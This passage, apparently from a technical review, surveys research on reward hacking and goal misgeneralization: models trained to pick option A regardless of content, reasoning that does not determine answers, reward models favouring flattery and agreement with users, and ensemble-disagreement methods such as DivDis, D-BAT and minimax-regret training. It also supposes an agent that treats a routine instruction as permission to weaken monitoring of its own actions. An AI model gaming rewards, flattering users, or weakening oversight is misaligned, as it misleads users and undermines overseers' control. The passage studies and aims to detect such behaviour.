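In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a close analogue of CoinRun without installing any policy beforehand. They turned school math problems into multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A, and used them to train ten language models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families by reinforcement learning. The intended cue is the content of the options, and the proxy is their position. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same 1,266 questions with the options shuffled.

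On 135 new questions with shuffled options, many of the models trained with the answer at A kept choosing A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, compared with 67% after training with shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

The first part of Proposition 2.1 may explain why the smaller models switched. Always choosing A is rewarded on every training question, while solving the problem is rewarded only when the model gets the math right. A model that is right two thirds of the time therefore gets more reward from the proxy than from the intended cue. A model that solves nearly every problem would gain little by switching, and it starts out far more likely to solve a problem than to choose A without solving it.

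This hypothesis doesn't fully explain why Llama 3.1-8B came to rely on position. One possible reason is that the first stage of training allowed only single-letter responses. Without room to reason, even a capable model would have trouble solving the problems, which would make it more likely to rely on position.

The trained models often worked out the right answer and then failed to choose it. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but chose A. A program that looked for the right number in the reasoning found such mismatches in 19% of this model's responses, while a language model acting as judge found them in 66%. The judge probably overcounted, since it also reported 31% for Gemma 3 1B after shuffled training, where the program found 6%. Even if the rate was only 19%, Qwen2.5-3B kept some of its ability to solve the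 problems, as Shah's definition of goal misgeneralization requires.

### Reasoning that doesn't determine the answer

A model's written reasoning may not reveal which cue it relies on. The juice-box example illustrates this, and Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Of Chains and Gains*. They studied models that take an image, write out some reasoning and then rate the image's quality. Reinforcement learning rewarded ratings that agreed with people's, regardless of the reasoning.

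To measure how much each model's ratings depended on its reasoning, the researchers replaced the reasoning with text the same model had written about a different image. In an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the correlation between the model's ratings and people's from 0.60 to 0.05. In a version trained to rank images in the right order, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. A trained 32-billion-parameter model still relied heavily on its reasoning, and its correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.39.

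Li and colleagues also planted text cues that correlated with the ratings during training. The models learned to exploit them, even when the wording had nothing to do with image quality. The same text had no such effect when it didn't correlate with the ratings. A better score after training can therefore come from a proxy, even when a plausible explanation accompanies it.

### From math problems to other questions

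Mishra and colleagues also checked whether the preference for option A spread beyond math. On 50 exam questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after shuffled training. The difference is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 questions.

They then asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, compared with 4% before training, and never when it was option B. The model had learned from its math training to favor the letter A, which could have been mistaken for violent values if the options had not been swapped. Most of the larger Qwen and Llama models almost never chose the harmful option.

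Further training with shuffled options only partly removed the habit. After 200 more steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A. In two of its three training runs, it also still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions. Its behavior on math problems therefore did not reliably show whether the habit was gone.

*Emergent misalignment* is a related effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow topic makes a language model behave badly across many topics. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses it together with goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization. Some of the training sets that produce emergent misalignment contain harmful advice, so the training itself teaches bad behavior, though the behavior spreads further than expected. In the math experiment, by contrast, every rewarded answer was correct.

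### What reward models reward

Many developers train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. It is meant to rely on the quality of a response, but it may rely on proxies such as length, formatting or agreement with the user.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each of them got right when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models endorsed it in 24% to 63% of cases. The 63% came from an older model based on DeBERTa and may partly reflect general unreliability, because that model also endorsed only 60% of correct suggestions. The evidence is clearer for a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, which endorsed 99.6% of correct suggestions but also 58%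 of wrong ones.

All five models also penalized hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The direction of the length bias varied by model. The DeBERTa model favored long answers, while several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

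Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and hedging by removing a single direction from a model's internal activity. The same method failed for agreement with the user, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. A plausible reason is that agreement is a partly valid cue. If users' suggestions are usually correct, a response that agrees with them is more likely to be correct.

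In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether such preferences differ from people's. They used a language model to rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, aiming to change nothing else. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people, using 100 pairs for each of the five features.

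The reward models' choices differed from people's in 39.4% of cases on average, with rates above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it almost as often. So a strong preference for a surface feature does not by itself show that a model relies on a proxy. The average also includes some noise in the human votes, since people may have been nearly evenly split on many pairs.

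The training data of these reward models contained only a slight preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two responses used jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time. Across all five features, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices on the rewritten pairs and at −0.12 with people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small regularities in their training data. Similarly, classifiers can rely on an easily detected cue more than its predictivity warrants. The evidence for reward models is weaker, because the rewritten responses may contain much more jargon than natural ones, and the researchers didn't vary how easy each feature was to detect.

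They did change the training data, however, by fine-tuning the reward models on additional pairs in which only the worse response had the feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already chosen flattering responses less often than people did.

### Removing one proxy can strengthen another

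Because several proxies can predict people's choices, penalizing one may only shift a model's reliance to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in a response. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

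The researchers interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Yunis observed something similar in image classifiers, which shifted to the harder photographs after he blocked the features they had learned first. Another, more direct explanation for the language model is that expressing doubt takes words, so a penalty on length also penalizes hedging. Rewarding short responses that still express doubt would help distinguish the two explanations.

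Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed collection of responses can give identical results whether such a correction has succeeded, shifted reliance to another proxy or led to worse responses, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the collection. The difference appears only in the responses that a language model produces after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes.

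### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model. Preference data leave many questions undecided, and on those questions the original language model can influence the reward model's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models based on either Llama or Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success," while the Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "love." The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference before they were trained as reward models.

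The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that many pairs didn't close the gap between these models and one based on Qwen.

The starting point here has an effect similar to that of an agent's earlier goals, which continued to affect its preferences after training on a new goal. The result also fits the idea that a policy has an advantage if it is more likely at the start, although Christian and colleagues didn't test this. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is the right answer to the question, so the experiment concerns underspecification rather than reliance on a proxy.

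### Why deployed systems are hard to diagnose

Reward models complicate the distinction between goal misgeneralization and reward misspecification. Suppose people preferred accurate responses to flattering ones, but the reward model learned to favor flattery because accurate responses were usually flattering too. The reward model has then generalized wrongly from correct labels. A language model that learns to flatter from this reward model's scores is doing what its own training rewarded, so its flattery is a case of reward misspecification. A user who receives a flattering answer can't tell which stage of training went wrong, or whether the raters liked flattery.

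To diagnose goal misgeneralization in a deployed agent, an investigator would have to know that training rewarded the intended behavior and that pursuing some other goal would have earned about as much reward. Developers seldom publish enough detail about the reward and the training situations to establish this. The investigator would also have to show that the agent was capable of the intended behavior, which outsiders can sometimes test with different prompts.

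Suppose an agent treats a routine instruction as permission to weaken monitoring of its actions. If training rewarded finished tasks without penalizing interference with monitoring, the problem is the reward. If training did penalize interference, but an instruction to proceed had always coincided with real permission, the agent may have learned to rely on the instruction as a proxy for permission. Alternatively, it may have misunderstood what the instruction covered, which would be a capability failure.

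A record of the agent's actions could look the same in all of these cases. Mishra's group could distinguish a habit of picking a particular letter from a preference for harm by swapping two options, and they knew to try this because they had placed every correct answer at A themselves. An outside investigator usually doesn't know which cues coincided in training, and can't retrain the agent with those cues separated to see whether its behavior changes.

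## Detecting a proxy by the disagreement between models

Comparing several trained models can reveal a proxy that the researcher did not suspect, whereas swapping two answer options or moving a coin only tests for one the researcher already has in mind. If two rules fit the training data, and some models have learned one while others have learned the other, the models will give different answers to inputs where the rules conflict. A researcher can run all the models on unlabeled inputs from the setting where the model will be used and examine the inputs on which their answers differ.

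Disagreement between models can reveal a proxy only if the models have learned different rules. Random initial weights can lead models to different rules when the cues are about equally strong, but when one cue is much easier to learn, every run may rely on it.

### How often two runs should disagree

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that a share c of the inputs are conflict inputs, each with two possible answers. Each training run independently adopts the proxy with probability p and otherwise adopts the intended cue, and the resulting model follows that cue on every input. It is then wrong only if it adopted the proxy, and only on conflict inputs, so the expected error is

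error = c × p

Two runs disagree on a conflict input if exactly one of them adopted the proxy. Either run can be the one that did, so the expected disagreement rate is

disagreement = 2 × c × p × (1 − p)

The table gives the values on conflict inputs alone, where c = 1. The last column is the number of runs a researcher needs for a 95% chance that at least one differs from the rest.

| Probability of adopting the proxy | Error | Disagreement of two runs | Runs needed |
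|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 18% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 2% | 299 |

An ordinary ensemble therefore reveals proxies that only some runs learn, by chance, and misses those that nearly every run learns. For example, the maze agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, so comparing six of them would probably expose the ambiguity. The CoinRun agents moved right under several seeds, so their p is probably close to 1, and comparing five or ten of them would reveal little.

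If there are no conflict inputs, c is zero and the disagreement is zero for every p. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives an example in which two goals share all their optimal policies in training. Two optimal agents may still act differently, for example by taking different routes that are equally short, but this difference is not evidence about their goals.

Real models also make ordinary mistakes, which the calculation leaves out. If 2% of the inputs are conflict inputs and p is 0.5, the proxy causes two runs to disagree on only 1% of all inputs. Two image classifiers that each have a 15% error rate may disagree on more than ten times as many for unrelated reasons. The overall disagreement rate is then of little use, and the researcher has to find out what the inputs the models disagree on have in common. Models can also rely partly on both cues, as in the linear example.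 If they all rely on the proxy to the same degree, they will give the same wrong answers.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

On ordinary test data, the rate at which two models disagree is a surprisingly good estimate of their error, and measuring it requires no labels. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of the inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them, depending on how many mistakes they share. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on the same images, changing only the initial weights or the order of the data. They found that the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

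In the calculation above, the two are equal only if p is 0.5. In real data, p varies from input to input, and the variation can balance out so that the two are equal. Jiang and colleagues prove that this happens, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is *calibrated*, meaning that an answer that 90% of its members give is right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

Suppose the runs split nine to one on every input, so that two runs disagree on 18% of the inputs. If the ensemble is calibrated, the majority is right on 90% of the inputs, and a typical run is wrong on 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of them. But if these are all conflict inputs and the majority follows the proxy, the majority is always wrong. Two runs still disagree on 18% of the inputs, but a typical run is wrong on 90% of them.

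Kirsch and Gal (2022) make a related objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. A researcher needs labels for new data to check whether an ensemble is calibrated on them, and with those labels could measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration gets worse as the ensemble's members disagree more, even on data like the training data. Jiang's group added the point about labels as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

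The equality still holds approximately under some changes in the data. Jiang's group trained ResNet-50s on photographs, artworks, cartoons or sketches of the same seven classes and tested them on the other kinds of picture. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, error and disagreement roughly matched except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. The researchers found the match surprising because one would expect pretraining to give all the networks the same biases, so that they rarely disagree.

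In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) studied which features different training runs share. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and treated the main directions of variation in each network's last layer as its features. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Networks that shared more features also tended to share more errors. These results suggest that runs differ mainly in the rarer features, so comparing models trained with different seeds is unlikely to detect a proxy that appears in most of the training images.

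Their results also conflict with part of the multi-view theory, which says that images showing several views are easier to classify. In CIFAR-10, networks classified images with few features correctly more often than images with many. The researchers used their own model of common and rare features to construct datasets from natural data, partly by merging classes, on which disagreement between models no longer matches error.

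### Training heads that disagree

To find a rule that ordinary runs almost never adopt, researchers have to change the training so that models are pushed apart. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a method called DivDis. It uses one network with two or more output layers, called *heads*, which share all the earlier layers. All heads learn to label the training data correctly. At the same time, the method pushes their answers apart on unlabeled *target data* from the setting where the model will be used. The loss is

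Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i R(f_i)

L is the cross-entropy loss of head f_i on the training data, and λ₁ and λ₂ are adjustable weights. I is the *mutual information* between the answers of two heads on the target data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I(f_i, f_j) = D_KL( p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j) )

Here ŷ_i is head i's answer, and D_KL is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two answers are statistically independent. The last term, R, keeps a head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix. Without it, a head could reduce I by giving the same answer to every target input.

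Minimizing mutual information avoids a problem with the simpler method of rewarding disagreement directly, which is that a head could always give the opposite of another head's answer on the target data and still rely on the same cue. If two heads each choose either of two classes half the time, their mutual information is zero when they agree on half of the inputs and 0.37 when they agree on 90% or 10% of them.

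The second stage chooses a head. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass and all the camels on sand. One head may learn the animal and the other the background. The method ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top few. A single photograph of a cow in a desert can be enough to identify the head that learned the animal.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis after removing every conflict input from the training data, so the proxy predicted the label perfectly there. The target data did contain conflict inputs. The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and proxy a model handles worst. The first five tasks use photographs. In the last task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

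| Label | Proxy | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| "Attractive" | Smile | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "never" | 22.8% | 71.5% |

The bird task also supports the prediction that ordinary ensembles miss strongly preferred proxies. An ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8%. Using labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because neither had learned to rely on the bird. The labels were useful only when training had already produced an accurate head to select.

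DivDis did worse than ordinary training on the hair task. Ordinary training scored higher on that task than on any other, so the networks probably already relied largely on the hair. Training the heads to disagree helps most when the networks would otherwise rely on the wrong cue.

On the images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy when the photograph was the intended cue, while ordinary training stayed at chance. One label was enough to choose the right head. A person could also choose using heat maps, which showed that on a training image one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph. This requires no label from the target data, but the person has to know that the photograph is the intended cue.

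The gains were smaller with a proxy that occurred naturally in the data. In chest X-rays, a thin drain is a sign of a collapsed lung because doctors insert it as treatment. Lee and colleagues measured how often a model ranked an image with a collapsed lung above one without. DivDis raised this figure from 71.7% to 73.7% for patients who had no drain and left it at about 90% for patients who had one.

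The method also worked less well when there were more than two cues. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph, all equally predictive. With four heads, the best head for each cue reached 99.4% accuracy on the digit, 75.1% on the house number, 66.1% on the clothing and 53.4% on the photograph. Chance was 50%, and the upper bound for the photograph was 68.7%, so the heads made almost no use of the photograph, the hardest cue.

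### Training a second model against the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after the other. Their method, D-BAT, starts with an ordinary model h₁. It then trains a second model h₂ to fit the same labels while disagreeing with h₁ on unlabeled data. The loss for h₂ is

L(h₂) + α A(h₁, h₂)

where α is an adjustable weight and A is the average, over the unlabeled inputs, of

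−log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The penalty is 3.9 if both models are 99% confident in the same class, and 0.02 if they are 99% confident in opposite classes.

The method comes from a worst-case argument. If some rule is right on both the training data and the new data, the error of h₁ on the new data can't exceed its largest possible disagreement there with a rule that fits the training data. D-BAT searches for that rule. In principle, the disagreement it finds indicates how wrong h₁ might be, whereas the disagreement between ordinary training runs can be far below the error. D-BAT's disagreement may overstate the error, though, because a flexible network can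 fit the training data and still give almost any answers elsewhere.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that the method works in a small case where color and shape both predict the label perfectly. If h₁ has learned color, h₂ learns shape, as long as the unlabeled data contain the two cues in new combinations. They also tested the method on image collections, and the table gives the accuracy of whichever of two models did better on a validation set. In the last column, the unlabeled images were of a different kind from the test images.

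| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled test images | D-BAT, other unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, label follows shape | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to clothing, label follows clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to photograph, label follows photograph | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Household objects, new image style | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
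| Tumor images, new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

(The ordinary scores in the table come from the tests with unlabeled test images. In the tests with other unlabeled images, ordinary training scored 27.1% on the colored digits and 51.7% on the household objects.)

The tumor images are the most useful evidence because their proxies come from real differences between hospitals. D-BAT still improved accuracy by 8.5 points when the unlabeled images came from a hospital other than the one in the test. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the same collection. For household objects, D-BAT made almost no difference to a single model, probably because the networks' errors there had causes other than reliance on a proxy.

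The choice of unlabeled images can matter a lot. In the third row, accuracy rose by 23 points when these images showed cars and trucks, as in the test, but by only eight when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen unlabeled data can also create a new shortcut. If the unlabeled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, h₂ can satisfy both parts of the loss without learning another cue, by giving the same answers as h₁ on the training images and the opposite answers on the unlabeled ones.

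### The mix of cues in the unlabeled data

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods under less favorable conditions. They first varied the share of conflict inputs in the unlabeled data (c in the earlier calculation). D-BAT worked best when every unlabeled input was a conflict input, and DivDis worked best when half were. On the joined digits and photographs, accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the share moved away from the best value.

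The two loss functions explain the difference. Suppose the first model follows the proxy, and let c be the share of unlabeled inputs on which the proxy and the intended rule disagree. D-BAT favors a second model that disagrees with the first on every unlabeled input, so the intended rule is ideal only if c is 1. DivDis favors models whose answers are statistically independent of each other, so in a balanced two-class problem the intended rule is ideal if c is 0.5.

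Benoit and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers on points in a square, using a version of DivDis that trains the heads one after the other. If half the unlabeled points are conflict inputs, D-BAT learns the opposite of the proxy rule and so is wrong even on the training data. If all the unlabeled points are conflict inputs, DivDis learns a diagonal boundary that mixes the two cues. On the joined images, neither adjusting the weight on disagreement nor training more models compensated for having the wrong proportion of conflict inputs in the unlabeled data.

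The effect was much smaller on photographs of celebrities, where hair color was the intended cue and gender the proxy.

| Share of conflict inputs in the unlabeled data | D-BAT | DivDis, heads trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

The best mix for each method was the same as before, but accuracy differed by less than two points between the first two rows. Removing all the conflict inputs lowered accuracy by at least eight points. These are average accuracies, so the losses on the rarest groups may be larger. Still, the results suggest that having some conflict inputs may matter more in practice than having the ideal share.

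### Architecture, pretraining and the number of models

Benoit and colleagues' second criticism is that forcing models to disagree doesn't ensure that any of them learns the intended rule. For example, with two unlabeled inputs, one model could be right only on the first, another only on the second, and a third on neither. No two of these models agree on more than half of the inputs, so they count as diverse, but none is right on more than half. The researchers prove that for some sizes of unlabeled set, including every power of two, there can be almost twice as many such models as inputs.

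This proves only that such useless models exist, not that training finds them. The second rules that the methods found were far from random, and networks learned them readily. Benoit and colleagues relabeled images with a learned rule, trained two new networks on those labels and measured how often the two agreed on other images. On CIFAR-10, the two networks agreed on 82% of images for rules from D-BAT and 81% for rules from DivDis, close to the 83% for the true labels and well above the 63% for random ones. But these rules matched the true labels on only 60% and 57% of the test images, where chance was 50%. Many natural rules can fit the training data, and the second one a method finds may be another proxy.

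Whether training models to disagree produces the intended rule depends heavily on the network's architecture and pretraining. On the bird task, a ResNet-50 trained by DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.3% when pretrained on ImageNet and 28.9% when started from random weights. For D-BAT, the figures were 59.1% and 25.3%. Across two tasks, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which combination was best. Training up to five models instead of two did not meaningfully improve the results.

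There is a reasonable answer to parts of this criticism. Pagliardini's group say they are looking for a rule among the few simplest ones that fit, so they never relied on disagreement alone. Ordinary training also depends on architecture and pretraining. The mix of inputs that suits DivDis is not especially contrived, since half of the inputs are conflict inputs if two classes are equally common and the proxy becomes unrelated to the label after training. Both methods did well on the tumor images, where nobody had arranged the mix.

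Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out training data was a fair guide to choosing the weights in their loss function, at least on the bird and celebrity photographs. There is no comparable guide to choosing a network's architecture and pretraining. Without labeled conflict inputs, a developer can't tell whether a network belongs to the 81% case or the 29% case.

The dependence on architecture may also be useful for detection. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each model a different architecture and pretraining, to make the methods less sensitive to a single bad choice. The same idea could help ordinary ensembles. Suppose one design adopts the proxy with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.2. Two runs of the first design disagree on about 2% of conflict inputs on average, but one run of each design disagrees on 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 79%. In one real case,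 reward models built on different language models kept different preferences after training on the same data, and changing the starting model revealed more than changing the seed probably would have.

### Attempts with agents

Disagreement is harder to use with agents, because an agent's actions determine which situations it encounters. If every copy runs past the coin, they all collect similar experience. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing possible reward functions instead of policies. Their method for CoinRun, ACE, belongs to the company Aligned AI, which has not published its details.

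The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, mostly moving right and receiving no reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. From these images and the original rewards, ACE produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. The method can show a person a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis, and the person picks the one that shows the goal. With the coin hypothesis selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps, using its own estimate as the reward.

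After a human chose between the two hypotheses, the ACE agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary agent. A version that received no human choice and pursued the average of both hypotheses got it in 65.4%. In the level where the ordinary agent jumped against the wall forever, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

The result is encouraging because choosing between two pictures is very little supervision. But the ACE agent also had extra training in the new kind of level, which could have improved its jumping and dodging. A control agent with the same extra training on the "go right" hypothesis would show how much of the gain came from the change of goal. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. CoinRun also has only two obvious candidate goals, so the test doesn't show whether ACE would find the right hypothesis among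 many.

Another approach takes less compute and looks for uncertainty within a single agent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, whenever the first was uncertain which action to take. The first agent rarely handed over control when it encountered the misplaced coin. It did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

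Any help improved the results, but asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. The researchers also tried using software that detects unusual inputs to decide when to ask. This software did about as well as asking at random when it was applied to the agent's internal activity, and its requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The helper given the screen image had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper given only the agent's internal activity had it ask 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all.

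That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because a helper can fail to use information available to it. Training a decoder to predict the coin's position from the agent's activity would be a more direct test. If the conclusion is right, the agents in an ensemble can't disagree about the coin, however many a researcher trains, because none of them registers it. Methods that force disagreement can still learn a cue that ordinary training would have ignored, because D-BAT trains each new model separately and DivDis continues to train the layers that its heads share.

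Another option is to read the model's rule directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of explicit tests on the input. Its case study on goal misgeneralization uses a small grid world in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. If the tree never checks where the goal is, a reader can see that the agent relies on the goal's usual position, without comparing several agents or finding an input on which the cues conflict. Large neural networks have no such list of tests, so reading their rules depends on progress in interpreting their internal activity.

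### From a disputed input to the intended answer

Finding an input on which models disagree doesn't show which model is right. In the calculation, the disagreement rate is 18% both when one run in ten adopts the proxy and when nine in ten do. A majority vote would usually give the intended answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second. With 11 runs in the second case, the majority follows the proxy more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging an ensemble can therefore make its answers more consistent but less accurate.

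The successful methods get the missing information from people. DivDis uses labels for disputed inputs, or a person's judgment about heat maps, and D-BAT's results depend on a labeled validation set. In CoinRun, a person chose the image with the coin. The information required can be small. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to select the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

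m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in error between the best head and the second best. For two heads whose errors differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels are enough for a 95% chance of choosing the better one. If the errors differ by only 10 points, it takes 877. Fewer labels are needed if the inputs on which the heads disagree are labeled first, because labels for the other inputs don't help to choose between the heads.

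These numbers hold only if the labels are right. A cow is easy to tell from a camel, but other disputed inputs are harder to label, such as a medical image on which experts differ or a plan whose consequences are hard to judge. The labeler may even rely on the same proxy as the model, for example by preferring a confident answer to an accurate one. More labels of this kind would then increase confidence in the wrong head.

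When no reliable answer is available, a system can still use disagreement as a reason for caution. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five classes of CIFAR-10, used the other five as unlabeled data, and then tested the ensembles on images from a different collection, CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave one of the five classes a probability above 0.9. For most images, the D-BAT ensembles' highest probability was below 0.7, and their accuracy on the original classes was less than one point lower. A system could pass such low-confidence inputs to a person or take no action, which would limit the harm from a proxy without identifying the intended cue.

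Correcting an agent requires more than detecting a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the agent can train in the levels that expose the proxy once the method has found them, and that the reward in those levels reliably favors the intended goal. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy or which levels expose it. The paper acknowledges that the assumption about the reward may fail in practice, because designers can misspecify rewards in such unusual cases.

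## Training on situations in which the goals come apart

The most direct way to keep an agent from learning a proxy is to train it in situations where following the proxy reduces its reward. Langosco's group did this by moving the coin in as few as 2% of CoinRun levels, but they already knew which proxy the agent had learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines whether a training method can find such situations when the proxy isn't specified in advance.

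### Regret and conflict levels

A *level* θ is one particular layout of a game, and a *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. V(π; θ) is the reward that the policy earns in that level on average, with later rewards discounted. The policy's *regret* is its shortfall from the best possible policy for the level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In an unsolvable level, every policy has zero regret because none can do better.

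The paper calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, so pursuing the proxy optimally never loses reward. In a *C-distinguishing* level, which is a conflict level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best reward for the intended goal.

A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is an increase in the share of conflict levels, from α in training to β in deployment. The shift is dangerous when α is near zero and β is near one.

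### Why average reward can leave conflicts unlearned

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward over the training levels. Suppose the best policy gets a reward of 1 in every level, 1% of the training levels are conflict levels, and a policy that follows the proxy gets no reward in those conflict levels.

| Policy | Average reward in training | Largest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|
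| Pursues the intended goal perfectly | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pursues the proxy perfectly | 0.99 | 1 |
| Pursues the intended goal but fails 2% of the time in every level | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The proxy policy has a higher average reward than the clumsy one. But in a deployment made up entirely of conflict levels, the proxy policy would earn nothing and the clumsy one would earn 0.98.

Theorem 1 generalizes the example. Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose that it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, one of those policies pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC in deployment. The theorem does not show that training is likely to stop at this policy.

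*Minimax-regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

min over π of max over θ of G(π; θ)

It works like a game in which an adversary picks the levels where the policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those levels. The adversary would pick only conflict levels for the proxy policy in the table, which would raise the average loss per level from 0.01 to 1.

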